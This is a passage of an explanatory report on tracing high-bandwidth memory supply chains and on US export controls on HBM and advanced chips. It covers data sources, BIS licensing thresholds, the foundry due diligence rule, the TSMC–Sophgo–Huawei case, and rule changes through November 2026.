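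Governments can collect more precise data than they publish. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a notice to US exporters, introduced a code for shipments under a special license exception for HBM. Under that exception, the number of stacks sent to a packaging site must match the number that comes back in finished chips, and the exporter must give BIS records showing this on request. These filings can link a quantity to a date and a route, but they cover only exporters who use the exception, and outside researchers don't normally have access to them.

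### Filings, courts and unnamed sources

Company filings are among the most reliable documents because listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors. However, they are more useful for finding totals than for tracing business relationships. Even together, the accounts of SK Hynix and Nvidia don't establish who bought what, and they can't show what is inside a particular chip.

Courts can order people to hand over documents that no company would publish. The Seoul prosecution of a former SK Hynix employee, for example, made public his alleged dealings with Huawei's chip design company. But court records cover only the conduct in dispute and often appear years later, and judges may keep commercial details sealed. Until the court rules, an indictment is also only the prosecution's account. The Seoul case is evidence of who wanted to learn how to make HBM, but it doesn't show whose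 HBM Huawei was using.

Leaks can reveal quantities and routes, where physical evidence is weakest. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relied on unnamed industry sources for figures on how many logic dies TSMC had made for Huawei and what share of Huawei's chips had completed packaging. TrendForce's report on the study qualifies the resulting estimate of finished chips with "if this is true". An insider may be the only person who can supply such numbers, but may also have a motive to exaggerate or know only one part of the supply chain.

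Reports from brokers, the firms that advise investors on shares, often combine all of these sources. Bernstein's comparison of Samsung and SK Hynix is relatively easy to assess because it is known to rest on regional export statistics. Many other reports cite only "supply chain checks", which could mean several conversations with buyers or a single rumor. If five news sites repeat one broker's estimate, the repetition adds little confidence because they all rely on the same source.

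### Inferring hidden links

Some researchers try to fill the gaps in supplier data statistically. *Reconstructing supply networks*, a 2023 review by Mungo and co-authors, covers models that learn from known supplier-customer pairs and then estimate which other companies probably trade with each other. The models typically use the companies' size, industry and location. Much of this work began with a different aim; Mori and colleagues, for instance, used data on about 30,000 Japanese manufacturers to recommend new business partners.

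Brintrup and colleagues tested such a model on the suppliers of the carmakers Jaguar, Saab and Volvo. The review reports an AUROC of around 0.8, which means the model would score a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team later used graph neural networks, which can also learn from the pattern of connections around each company.

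An AUROC of 0.8 is much less impressive when real links are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 possible pairs of companies, of which 100 really trade, a model with that score might find 70 of the real links but also wrongly flag a quarter of the other 9,900 pairs, or 2,475. Only about one in 36 of its suggestions would be correct. Real links are rare in practice too, since most companies trade with only a tiny fraction of all others. An investigator could use the output to decide which companies to look at first, but it wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse any of them.

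Outsiders can also try to infer supply links from which companies grow and shrink together. *Revealing production networks from firm growth dynamics* (2023) used supply links from FactSet, a financial data company, and found that connected companies' growth rates were on average more closely correlated than those of random pairs. The correlation weakened with each step along the supply chain. The study then tried to recover the links from the growth data, using random networks as a benchmark.

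Neither approach is well suited to HBM. Demand for AI chips moves the sales of all the large memory makers and many of their customers at once, so a strong correlation doesn't show which of them trade with each other. The models learn from recorded relationships, but a supplier hiding a sale may deliberately use intermediaries unlike its normal customers. Even a correct prediction would establish only that two companies do business. SK Hynix and Nvidia have publicly said that they do, but that doesn't reveal whose memory is in a given chip. The models are likely to be more useful further along the chain, where an investigator needs to narrow down many distributors and server makers to a shortlist.

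The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who made the part? | How many? | When? | By what route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown | Yes, for the sample | No | Sometimes the approximate date of manufacture, not of sale | No |
| Identity data in the memory | Yes, if the reading is trustworthy | No | Week of manufacture, not of sale | First buyer only, with the maker's records |
| Customs data | Sometimes, from the location of the plant | Value of a broader category | Month of export | Next destination only |
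| Company filings | Some suppliers, few customers | Revenue, rarely units | Quarter or year | Rarely |
| Court records | Sometimes, for the conduct in dispute | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Leaks and broker reports | Possibly, but hard to check | Possibly, but hard to check | Possibly, but hard to check | Possibly, but hard to check |
| Network reconstruction | No, only which companies probably trade | No | No | Possible intermediaries |

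## What do US export rules say about memory?

Until December 2024, companies could sell HBM to most Chinese buyers without a US license. The US controls of October 2022 and October 2023 covered AI chips and chipmaking equipment but restricted memory sales only for certain buyers and uses, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese companies could therefore import large quantities of HBM for their own AI chips.

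The HBM controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on December 2, 2024. Companies did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31, which left buyers four weeks to stock up. Shipments under existing orders that were already in transit on January 6, 2025 could continue until February 3, so a stack that reached China in January 2025 may have arrived legally.

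### How the rule defines HBM

The US control list has a numbered entry for each type of controlled product. Entry 3A090 already covered advanced AI chips, and the rule added HBM to it as 3A090.c. The new paragraph covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack (square millimeters)

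If the stack comes in a package of its own, the seller uses the package's bandwidth and area instead.

A typical stack of HBM2, a generation from 2016, measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimeters, or 92 square millimeters, and transfers 256 gigabytes a second. Its density is 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8, so the rule covers it. A stack of HBM3E transfers more than 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it would need an area of at least 500 square millimeters, several times that of a real stack, to fall outside the rule. By contrast, a chip of GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, transfers about 64 gigabytes a second from a package of 168 square millimeters, a density of only 0.4.

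The threshold for bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area, separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that all HBM then in production exceeded it. The agency chose density over total bandwidth so that the control would still apply if a chip used more stacks of a smaller size. Halving both the bandwidth and the area of a stack leaves its density unchanged. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow the JEDEC standards, so a company can't avoid the control by developing its own type of HBM.

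### Which sales need a license

A seller needs a license to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The seller also needs one to supply a company anywhere else if it knows, or has reason to know, that the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. For example, CSIS says Huawei can't get around the rule by buying advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

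BIS reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them. But it normally approves applications for plants in China whose owners are based elsewhere, such as a Korean company's plant. The rule also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese importer would need a US license to resell a stack to another Chinese company.

A control on exports from the United States alone would miss most of the world's HBM, because SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs in South Korea. BIS can control HBM made abroad under a foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with US technology or tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that foreign-made HBM became subject to this rule when BIS added HBM to entry 3A090. The rule applies only if the HBM meets its conditions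 on how it was made and who will receive it.

In practice, the production condition excludes very little. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix use US equipment to make all their chips. In a separate part of the December 2024 rule that covers chipmaking equipment, BIS says companies can presume that any integrated circuit was made with at least one US tool. A Korean company may therefore need US permission to sell Korean-made memory to a Chinese customer, even if the memory never enters the United States.

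### The exception for packaging

Some companies have ordinary chips packaged in China, and a few of those chips use HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets them continue without applying for a license each time, under these conditions:

- The seller's headquarters are in the United States or an allied country in Country Group A:5, which includes South Korea, and it has no parent company in China or another D:5 country.
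- The memory has a bandwidth density below 3.3.
- The designer of the finished chip buys the memory directly, and the seller ships it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part, and the only intermediaries allowed are freight or customs agents that the packaging site has hired.
- The packaging doesn't take place at a facility in China that produces advanced chips.
- The finished chip isn't powerful enough to fall under 3A090 itself, although a separate temporary license allows some exceptions.

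The density limit allows little beyond HBM2. The stack in the example above qualifies, at 2.8. A faster version of HBM2, which transfers 307 gigabytes a second from the same area, is slightly over the limit, at 3.34. Under the rule's text, the country-wide control begins at 2, and 3.3 applies only to the exception. CSIS describes 3.3 as the threshold for the control itself, which is close to the practical result. Government officials told CSIS that they intended to let China keep buying HBM2, with strict checks on who would use it and for what.

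The checks depend on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is a US or allied company, the site must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer named in the deal. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the memory seller, which counts the stacks in them and compares the total with the number it shipped. The chips may go to the designer only after this check.

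If the discrepancy exceeds 1 percent, or 100 stacks in a shipment of 10,000, the seller must hold back the finished chips and stop supplying HBM to both the designer and the packaging site until it has resolved the problem. Packaging errors destroy some chips, so there may be an innocent explanation. If the seller can't find one, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of discovering it. The report must give the shipment date, the numbers sent and returned, the designer, the packaging site, the intended use, and what the seller is doing to resolve the problem.

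The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about ten such reports a year. The seller has to compare only the totals, not the serial numbers stored in the stacks.

### Memory that is already in a chip

3A090.c applies to memory stacks that a company ships separately. If a packaging firm has joined the stacks to a logic die and the finished package's main function is processing, the seller classifies the whole package by its processor.

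The main measure for processors is "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the values processed. A chip that can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, enough to make it a controlled AI chip under 3A090.a. A chip with a third of that score also qualifies if it has enough performance per unit area of silicon. Memory plays no part in the calculation, so two packages with identical processors get the same classification even if one has a single stack of memory and the other has eight.

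Under the rule's technical note, a memory stack with a base die still counts as HBM, not as a processor, if the only logic die attached to it is a control interface. Custom HBM could make this distinction harder to apply, because its base die takes over some of the processor's functions. The classification depends on whether processing is the package's "dominant function", but the note gives no numerical test for that.

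BIS explains in the rule that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM and that it wanted to stop China from using separate stacks to make more of these chips. It considered the controls on finished products sufficient for memory already inside them. Exporting an advanced AI chip to China requires a license anyway, so requiring another for its memory would add paperwork but little protection. US export rules also generally treat a part as belonging to the machine it is built into.

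A Chinese company may be able to get a US license for Nvidia's H200 AI chip, but it has little chance of getting one for the same memory on its own. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Treating the chip and its memory differently makes sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese chipmakers. An H200 gives its buyer more computing power, whereas separate memory stacks would help Huawei compete with Nvidia. AI Frontiers describes a similar rationale for the H200 decision, that Chinese companies will have less reason to buy Chinese chips if they can get better American ones.

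A rule that covered memory inside finished products would also be harder to follow, because every seller would have to know what memory its products contained. Many companies in BIS's survey couldn't trace even their ordinary chips. BIS also notes that some HBM may end up in harmless consumer electronics. However, a rule limited to HBM would affect far fewer products than one covering ordinary chips.

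Critics see a gap in the treatment of packaged memory, because BIS's argument only works if the finished package needs a license. If the processor falls below the thresholds, 3A090 doesn't restrict the package, however much memory it contains. AI Frontiers reports that companies have used this gap to move memory to China, but gives no volumes. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis think the problem has been contained, because the revenues of the companies involved have returned to normal. That is reasonable evidence about those companies, but it wouldn't reveal smaller shipments by others.

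BIS has since used memory as a clue to what a package is for. Its foundry due diligence rule sets a transistor limit above which a foundry or packaging firm must presume that a package is a controlled AI chip (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). From 2027, the limit is higher for packages without HBM. This affects only how companies judge the processor, and memory still has no control of its own once it is inside a package.

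### What BIS can see

The rule doesn't create a register of memory stacks. Most HBM never comes to BIS's attention as memory, because SK Hynix and Samsung need no license to send it to Taiwan for packaging with a US designer's logic dies. The table shows what BIS learns about Korean-made memory in some typical cases.

| Shipment | What BIS learns about the memory |
|---|---|
| Stacks sent to Taiwan for a US designer's AI chips | Nothing routinely |
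| HBM3E stacks sold openly to a Chinese company | The details in the license application, which BIS would normally deny |
| HBM2 stacks sent to a US- or allied-owned packaging site in China under the exception | The site's written confirmation, if BIS asks for it |
| HBM2 stacks sent to a Chinese-owned packaging site under the exception | The seller's count, if BIS asks for it, and a report if the seller can't explain a discrepancy of more than 1 percent |
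| A finished AI chip that needs a license | The chip's type and buyer, but not necessarily who made its memory |
| A finished chip that needs no license | Nothing routinely |

The HBM records no longer cover a stack once it is built into a processor package. For memory shipped under the exception, the last document covering the stack is the packaging site's confirmation or the seller's count. Any later license application or export filing describes the finished chip, so BIS may learn where the chip went but not whose memory it contains.

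Two other requirements create records, but neither fills these gaps. Exporters must put the classification 3A090.c on the commercial invoice so the recipient knows the memory is controlled, but BIS doesn't automatically receive a copy. The license code announced in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* appears in US export filings, which a Korean company normally doesn't have to submit when it ships from South Korea to China.

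The system therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to check and report. CSIS notes that BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it exerts much of its influence by shaping companies' own compliance procedures. An honest seller will tell BIS if it finds stacks missing, but a company that illegally resells memory within China won't apply for the license it needs.

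### South Korea and China

SK Hynix and Samsung can both use the packaging exception, but their newest memory is far too fast to qualify. In practice, the rule closed the Chinese market to their most valuable products, except for sales to foreign-owned plants. Samsung probably had more to lose. When the rule came out, CSIS named it as the most important source of Huawei's HBM, whereas SK Hynix had suspended sales to Huawei in 2020 and relies mainly on US customers. Neither company can easily defy the rule, because both need US equipment to run their factories. Complying also costs them less now that demand for HBM exceeds supply, because they can sell the same memory elsewhere.

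South Korea's industry ministry said in December 2024 that the controls might have some effect on Korean HBM makers, but that the companies could limit the damage by switching to forms of export that the US rules allow.

South Korea could adopt similar controls of its own. The December 2024 rule exempts companies from some of its restrictions on chipmaking equipment if their home countries do so. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was meant to encourage South Korea to join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in restricting such equipment. But CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to remain subject to the US rule, because China would then have less reason to retaliate against South Korea. The exemption also doesn't cover memory, so joining wouldn't by itself free Samsung or SK Hynix from the HBM controls.

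China responded the day after BIS announced the controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials are important for making electronics and weapons. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease the HBM controls as part of a trade deal. This suggests that the shortage of memory was hurting Chinese chipmakers, though governments in trade talks also ask for concessions they don't urgently need. The H200 decision gave Chinese companies another way to get chips with fast memory, but it didn't help Chinese chip designers who need to buy HBM stacks separately.

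### Changes up to December 2026

Since 2024, BIS has tightened its controls on making HBM more than its controls on selling it. China can also make its own memory, so BIS restricts who can supply equipment and US expertise to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM. Until December 2024, a factory met that definition if the smallest repeating features on its chips had a "half-pitch" of 18 nanometers or less. Manufacturers could stay outside the definition and still fit more memory into the same area by using more compact memory cells or stacking the dies.

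The December 2024 rule replaced the half-pitch test with limits based on the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter. BIS took the numbers from an industry roadmap, then found that real 18-nanometer DRAM was less dense than the roadmap assumed, so some factories it had meant to cover were still outside the definition. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the limits:

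| A DRAM chip counts as advanced if it has | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A memory cell area below | 0.0019 square micrometers | 0.0026 square micrometers |
| Or a memory density above | 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter | 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter |
| Or more through-silicon vias per die than | No limit | 3,000 |

The density test counts the capacity of all the layers in a stack but the area of only one, so even old HBM easily exceeds the limit. An HBM2 stack with 8 gigabytes, or 64 gigabits, on 92 square millimeters has a density of about 0.7 gigabits per square millimeter. The January rule also corrected the definition, which had measured capacity in gigabytes although the limit was in gigabits. Anyone who followed the original wording literally would have calculated a density eight times too low. According to AI Frontiers, the equipment controls still have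 a gap because the 2024 rules don't target the tools for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM will probably need.

The threshold for selling HBM appears unchanged since December 2024. The January 2025 rule's summary of its changes lists none to 3A090.c. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the license requirements that the January rule had added to entry 3A090. The January 2026 rule concerned how the bureau reviews applications for finished chips.

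The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, shows that this control covers everything in entry 3A090 except HBM. The exclusion makes sense because a company that rents computing power uses finished chips and does not need separate memory stacks.

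The new control shows that BIS can regulate a part after it is built into another product. According to Morrison Foerster, US-origin chips remain subject to the control even inside a foreign-made product. BIS has not applied the same approach to memory inside a processor package. The law firm's overview mentions no change to the HBM threshold. It reports that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which the control of Korean-made memory depends on.

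The rule also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. HBM is probably exempt, because BIS put the requirement in a paragraph of the regulations that has excluded HBM since December 2024. If so, a memory maker can still send stacks to a packaging plant in Malaysia without a license, as long as it has no reason to believe they are for a Chinese company.

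In the December 2024 rule, BIS included HBM in a temporary general license to give companies time to adjust. The license allows certain shipments to China for manufacturing without individual applications. It covers HBM that will go into consumer electronics, for example, but not HBM for AI chips that will end up with Chinese companies. This permission expires on December 31, 2026. Unless BIS extends it, companies that rely on it will have to qualify for the packaging exception or apply for an individual license.

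## What must chipmakers find out about their customers?

In October 2024, the teardown firm TechInsights found a logic die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US rules cut the company off. Reuters reported later that month that TSMC had told the US government about the discovery and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

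TSMC probably made millions of the dies. Unnamed sources told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million for Huawei's chips. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Neither figure comes from TSMC.

TSMC says it couldn't see where the dies went. It wrote in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it knows about the final use and users of the chips it makes. Heim thought TSMC should have refused the order anyway, because the design was for AI and the customer was Chinese.

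TSMC has not denied that it made the dies. There is no public proof that Sophgo knew they were going to Huawei, or that anyone at TSMC suspected it. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List of companies that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. BIS can list a company because of the risk it poses, without proving a violation in court. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that a fine could reach $1 billion or more. Under US export law, a company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know its sale was illegal, so a foundry has good reason to look closely at its customers.

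### Why the customer's word was not enough

Since October 2023, BIS guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches a logic die computes with. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate before shipping, and to consult BIS or apply for a license if doubts remained.

Explaining its foundry due diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives several reasons why the existing approach wasn't working. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are powerful enough to count as controlled AI chips, so a foundry could receive an order for one without any warning. A customer could also have the die packaged elsewhere, in a more powerful product than the foundry expected. A foundry might be unable to check a customer's claims because its contract could forbid it from analyzing the design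 file, and even with the file, performance can be hard to judge.

The first Ascend 910, which Huawei presented in 2019, shows how a die could stay below the old warning level. Its main die measured about 456 square millimeters. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into each square millimeter, so a die that size would count as having about 41 billion. The die that Sophgo ordered may have been a different size.

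BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that are easier to verify and don't depend on what the customer says the chip is for. The foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can work with the packaging firm to determine the transistor count of a finished package.

### How the presumption works

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It applies when a foundry or packaging firm ships an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", meaning a logic die made with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. BIS presumes that any such die falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

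The assumption that a chip is meant for data centers matters because some chips for other uses are exempt from 3A090.a, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out. Without that assumption, a customer could describe a powerful chip as a gaming product and leave the foundry to prove otherwise.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- The chip designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS has vetted approved designers and accepts their own figures for a chip's performance. Authorized designers haven't passed that vetting, but they are based in Taiwan or in countries on two US lists of mostly friendly states, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS.
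- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm that BIS has approved packages the die and attests to the same thing.

If none of these applies, the foundry has to treat the die as a controlled AI chip and get a license wherever one is required. If the chip really is an AI chip, the license requirements still apply even when its designer is approved, as Nvidia is.

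Nobody has to count actual transistors. For each die, the rule uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per square millimeter × area of the die (square millimeters)

The foundry or packaging firm uses the total for the finished package, which matters because a designer can combine several modest dies into one powerful chip. The approximation also includes the whole area of the die, so a designer can't lower the count by leaving parts of it empty.

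HBM has a limited role in the test. Until the end of 2026, the limit for attestations is 30 billion transistors with or without HBM. For packages without it, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. The higher limit makes sense because most phone and laptop processors don't use HBM. The foundry or packaging firm has to know whether the package contains HBM, but it doesn't name the HBM's maker in the attestation.

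### One order, step by step

Suppose Alder, an invented company in Malaysia, asks a Taiwanese foundry to make a die for processing video. The die measures 250 square millimeters, and the foundry will use a 7-nanometer process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter. Alder has no Chinese owner and says it will sell the chips to television stations.

The process is more advanced than 16/14 nanometers, so BIS presumes that the die is an AI chip. Alder isn't on the list of approved designers, and it can't be authorized because Malaysia isn't on either of the two country lists. Under the January 2025 rule, whether the presumption can be overcome then depends on the packaging.

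The die counts as 25 billion transistors (250 × 100 million). If the foundry puts one die in each package at its plant in Taiwan, it can attest that the total is below 30 billion, and the presumption no longer applies. If Alder wants two dies in each package, the total is 50 billion and the foundry can't make that attestation. Adding HBM to the one-die version would make no difference, because that version is under the lower limit.

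Alder might instead ask the foundry for bare dies and hire its own packaging firm. If that firm is on BIS's list, it can make the attestation. Otherwise, the foundry has to treat even the one-die version as an AI chip, because nobody BIS trusts can confirm what will be in the package. The foundry can't clear the order on Alder's word about its television stations, even if Alder is telling the truth.

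The foundry still has duties after a successful attestation. If it learned that Alder was paying far above the market price, for example, it would have to find out why before shipping. But clearing the die by attestation creates no regular report to BIS, so the agency might never hear of Alder.

### Who is on the lists, and what BIS learns

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony from Japan and Infineon from Germany are also on it. Samsung is not, but it and TSMC are among the 24 approved packaging firms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials considered factors including each company's record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, any doubts about its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion.

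The foundry must report quarterly on the controlled or presumed AI chips it makes for authorized designers. The report gives each designer's name, address and contact person, describes the chips, and says how many the foundry sold that quarter. It also includes a vetting form that asks whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a US government screening list, and whether the order has suspicious features, such as a freight company as the final destination. The foundry must resolve any worrying answer before it goes ahead. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025, and those for August to October 2026 were due on November 30.

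BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while many companies design them, so a report from one foundry can cover dozens of designers. A list of new designers and the quantities they order would be particularly useful in a case like Sophgo's, where a little-known company ordered a very large number of dies.

However, the reports no longer cover a designer once it is approved, and the largest designers were approved from the start. BIS therefore gets no routine count of the logic dies that TSMC makes for Nvidia or AMD. The reports also cover only what the foundry sold and to whom, not where the finished chips went or whose memory is in them. Sophgo could not have become an authorized designer because it is Chinese. If its die was over the limit, the rule would have stopped its order through the presumption rather than through a report.

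### Objections from the industry

BIS accepted comments on the rule until March 14, 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, was among those that objected that month. The rule's text gives companies several grounds for complaint.

A transistor count is a poor way to recognize an AI chip. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, while Nvidia's A100, an AI data center chip, has 54 billion. The M3 Max uses no HBM, but it would still far exceed even the 2029 limit of 40 billion. Apple is an approved designer, so this doesn't affect its orders. A new company with a similar laptop processor would have to become authorized or approved, or the foundry would have to treat its product as an AI chip.

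BIS reasons that a more accurate measure, such as the number of calculations a chip can do per second, would depend on information from the customer, which a dishonest customer would falsify. The presumption is also not a ban. But these arguments are stronger for large companies than for small ones, because a false alarm mainly causes delay, and a startup with one product may not be able to wait.

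The lists may also protect established companies from competition, because foundries can accept orders from approved designers with fewer formalities and so have a reason to prefer them. BIS replies that most customers don't need to be on the list. Designers in places that qualify for authorized status bring in the vast majority of the foundries' revenue, and an unsuccessful application for approval doesn't create a new license requirement. That was a strong reply while authorized status had no time limit for individual companies. Once the application deadline passes, the status lasts only 180 days from the date of a designer's application. A company could then lose the status simply because BIS was slow to decide.

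BIS expected the rule to add 375 license applications a year across the industry. That suggests a modest burden, but the figure doesn't include the orders that companies might abandon or the time they would spend persuading a foundry that they didn't need a license.

Companies may also reasonably worry about confidentiality, because the reports give BIS the names and quantities of products that a designer may not have announced. The foundry already has this information because it makes the dies, so competitors would learn nothing from the reports unless BIS leaked them.

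### Doubts about enforcement in 2026

The simpler route to authorized status was originally due to end on April 13, 2026, after which a designer would have to apply for approval to be authorized. Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved it to December 31, 2026. A company that applies on the last day can keep its authorized status until late June 2027 while BIS considers the application.

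That July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether BIS was still enforcing the rule. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, did the same in August. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce the rule so that chipmakers adequately check their customers.

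Some of the confusion may come from the foundry rule's connection to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS also issued in January 2025 and which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to almost any country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working in tandem. The foundry rule determines which dies count as AI chips, but the worldwide license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

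This left the foundry rule in place but with much less force in many countries. In the invented example, a foundry would still have had to presume that Alder's package with two dies was an AI chip. But without the worldwide requirement, sending an AI chip to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally didn't require a license. The presumption still mattered for orders from China, where the license requirement predated both rules.

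The April extension is evidence that BIS regarded the foundry rule as valid, because BIS wouldn't need to move a deadline in a rule that no longer applied. But it is little evidence that BIS enforces the rule, which could remain in effect without anyone checking whether the quarterly reports arrive. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many foundries file them or what BIS does with the information. A published penalty for a missing or false report would be better evidence of enforcement.

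### What changed in November

On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

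The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China and the other countries that were already subject to a license requirement before 2025, and to Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS added because of the risk of diversion. For the five added countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

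The rule also makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome for designers in all these places. The Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says that an attestation about the transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of them, and that the designer must instead be approved or authorized. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up a designer in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips that stay under the transistor limit.

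For Alder, the change makes a large difference:

| Alder's order | January 2025 rule | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One die per package, which the foundry packages in Taiwan | The foundry's attestation overcomes the presumption | The presumption stands |
| One die per package, with an approved packaging firm | The packaging firm's attestation overcomes the presumption | The presumption stands |
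| Two dies per package | The presumption stands | The presumption stands |
| Any of these, if Alder becomes an approved designer | Alder's status overcomes the presumption | Alder's status overcomes the presumption |
| Any of these, if Alder and its owners are South Korean | Authorized status overcomes the presumption, and the foundry reports to BIS | The same, but from 2027 only if Alder has applied for approval |

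If Alder were South Korean and its package had only one die, it could still rely on an attestation without ever applying for approval. A Malaysian Alder has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for approval, or its foundry has to treat the die as an AI chip and get a license to send it to Malaysia. Either way, BIS learns that Alder exists. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from places like Malaysia that want to use advanced factories in third countries.

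The burden falls partly on companies that have done nothing suspicious. 이 notes that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations, and reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms could suffer. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean. Not every designer in the five countries expects trouble. Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions* reports the view of a Malaysian chip design company. The company has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but the claim is plausible for any designer whose products use older manufacturing processes, which the presumption doesn't cover.

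The change also makes it more important for a foundry to know its customer. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could clear a small chip by examining the chip itself. Now it must first establish where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects foreign foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Ownership is harder to verify than die size because the foundry has to rely on company registers, bank references and the customer's own statements. If a designer hides its Chinese parent well enough, the foundry may unknowingly apply the wrong test. BIS has therefore closed a gap for designers whose location or ownership is known, but the harder cases still depend on the kind of information that was missing in 2024.

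### The same problem with finished chips

Companies that sell finished AI chips also have trouble finding out who is behind an order. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. The newspaper said Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating the company.

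Those reports establish that Megaspeed was a large buyer and that two governments were looking into it, but not that it diverted any chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. Its checks could show that chips were in the right building, but that wouldn't establish who ultimately controlled Megaspeed or who was using the chips over the internet.

The November rule covers remote use by requiring a license for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies if the seller knows that those companies will get access to a total processing performance of more than 12 million. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so around 760 of them would reach it. Data centers that operate as one system count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

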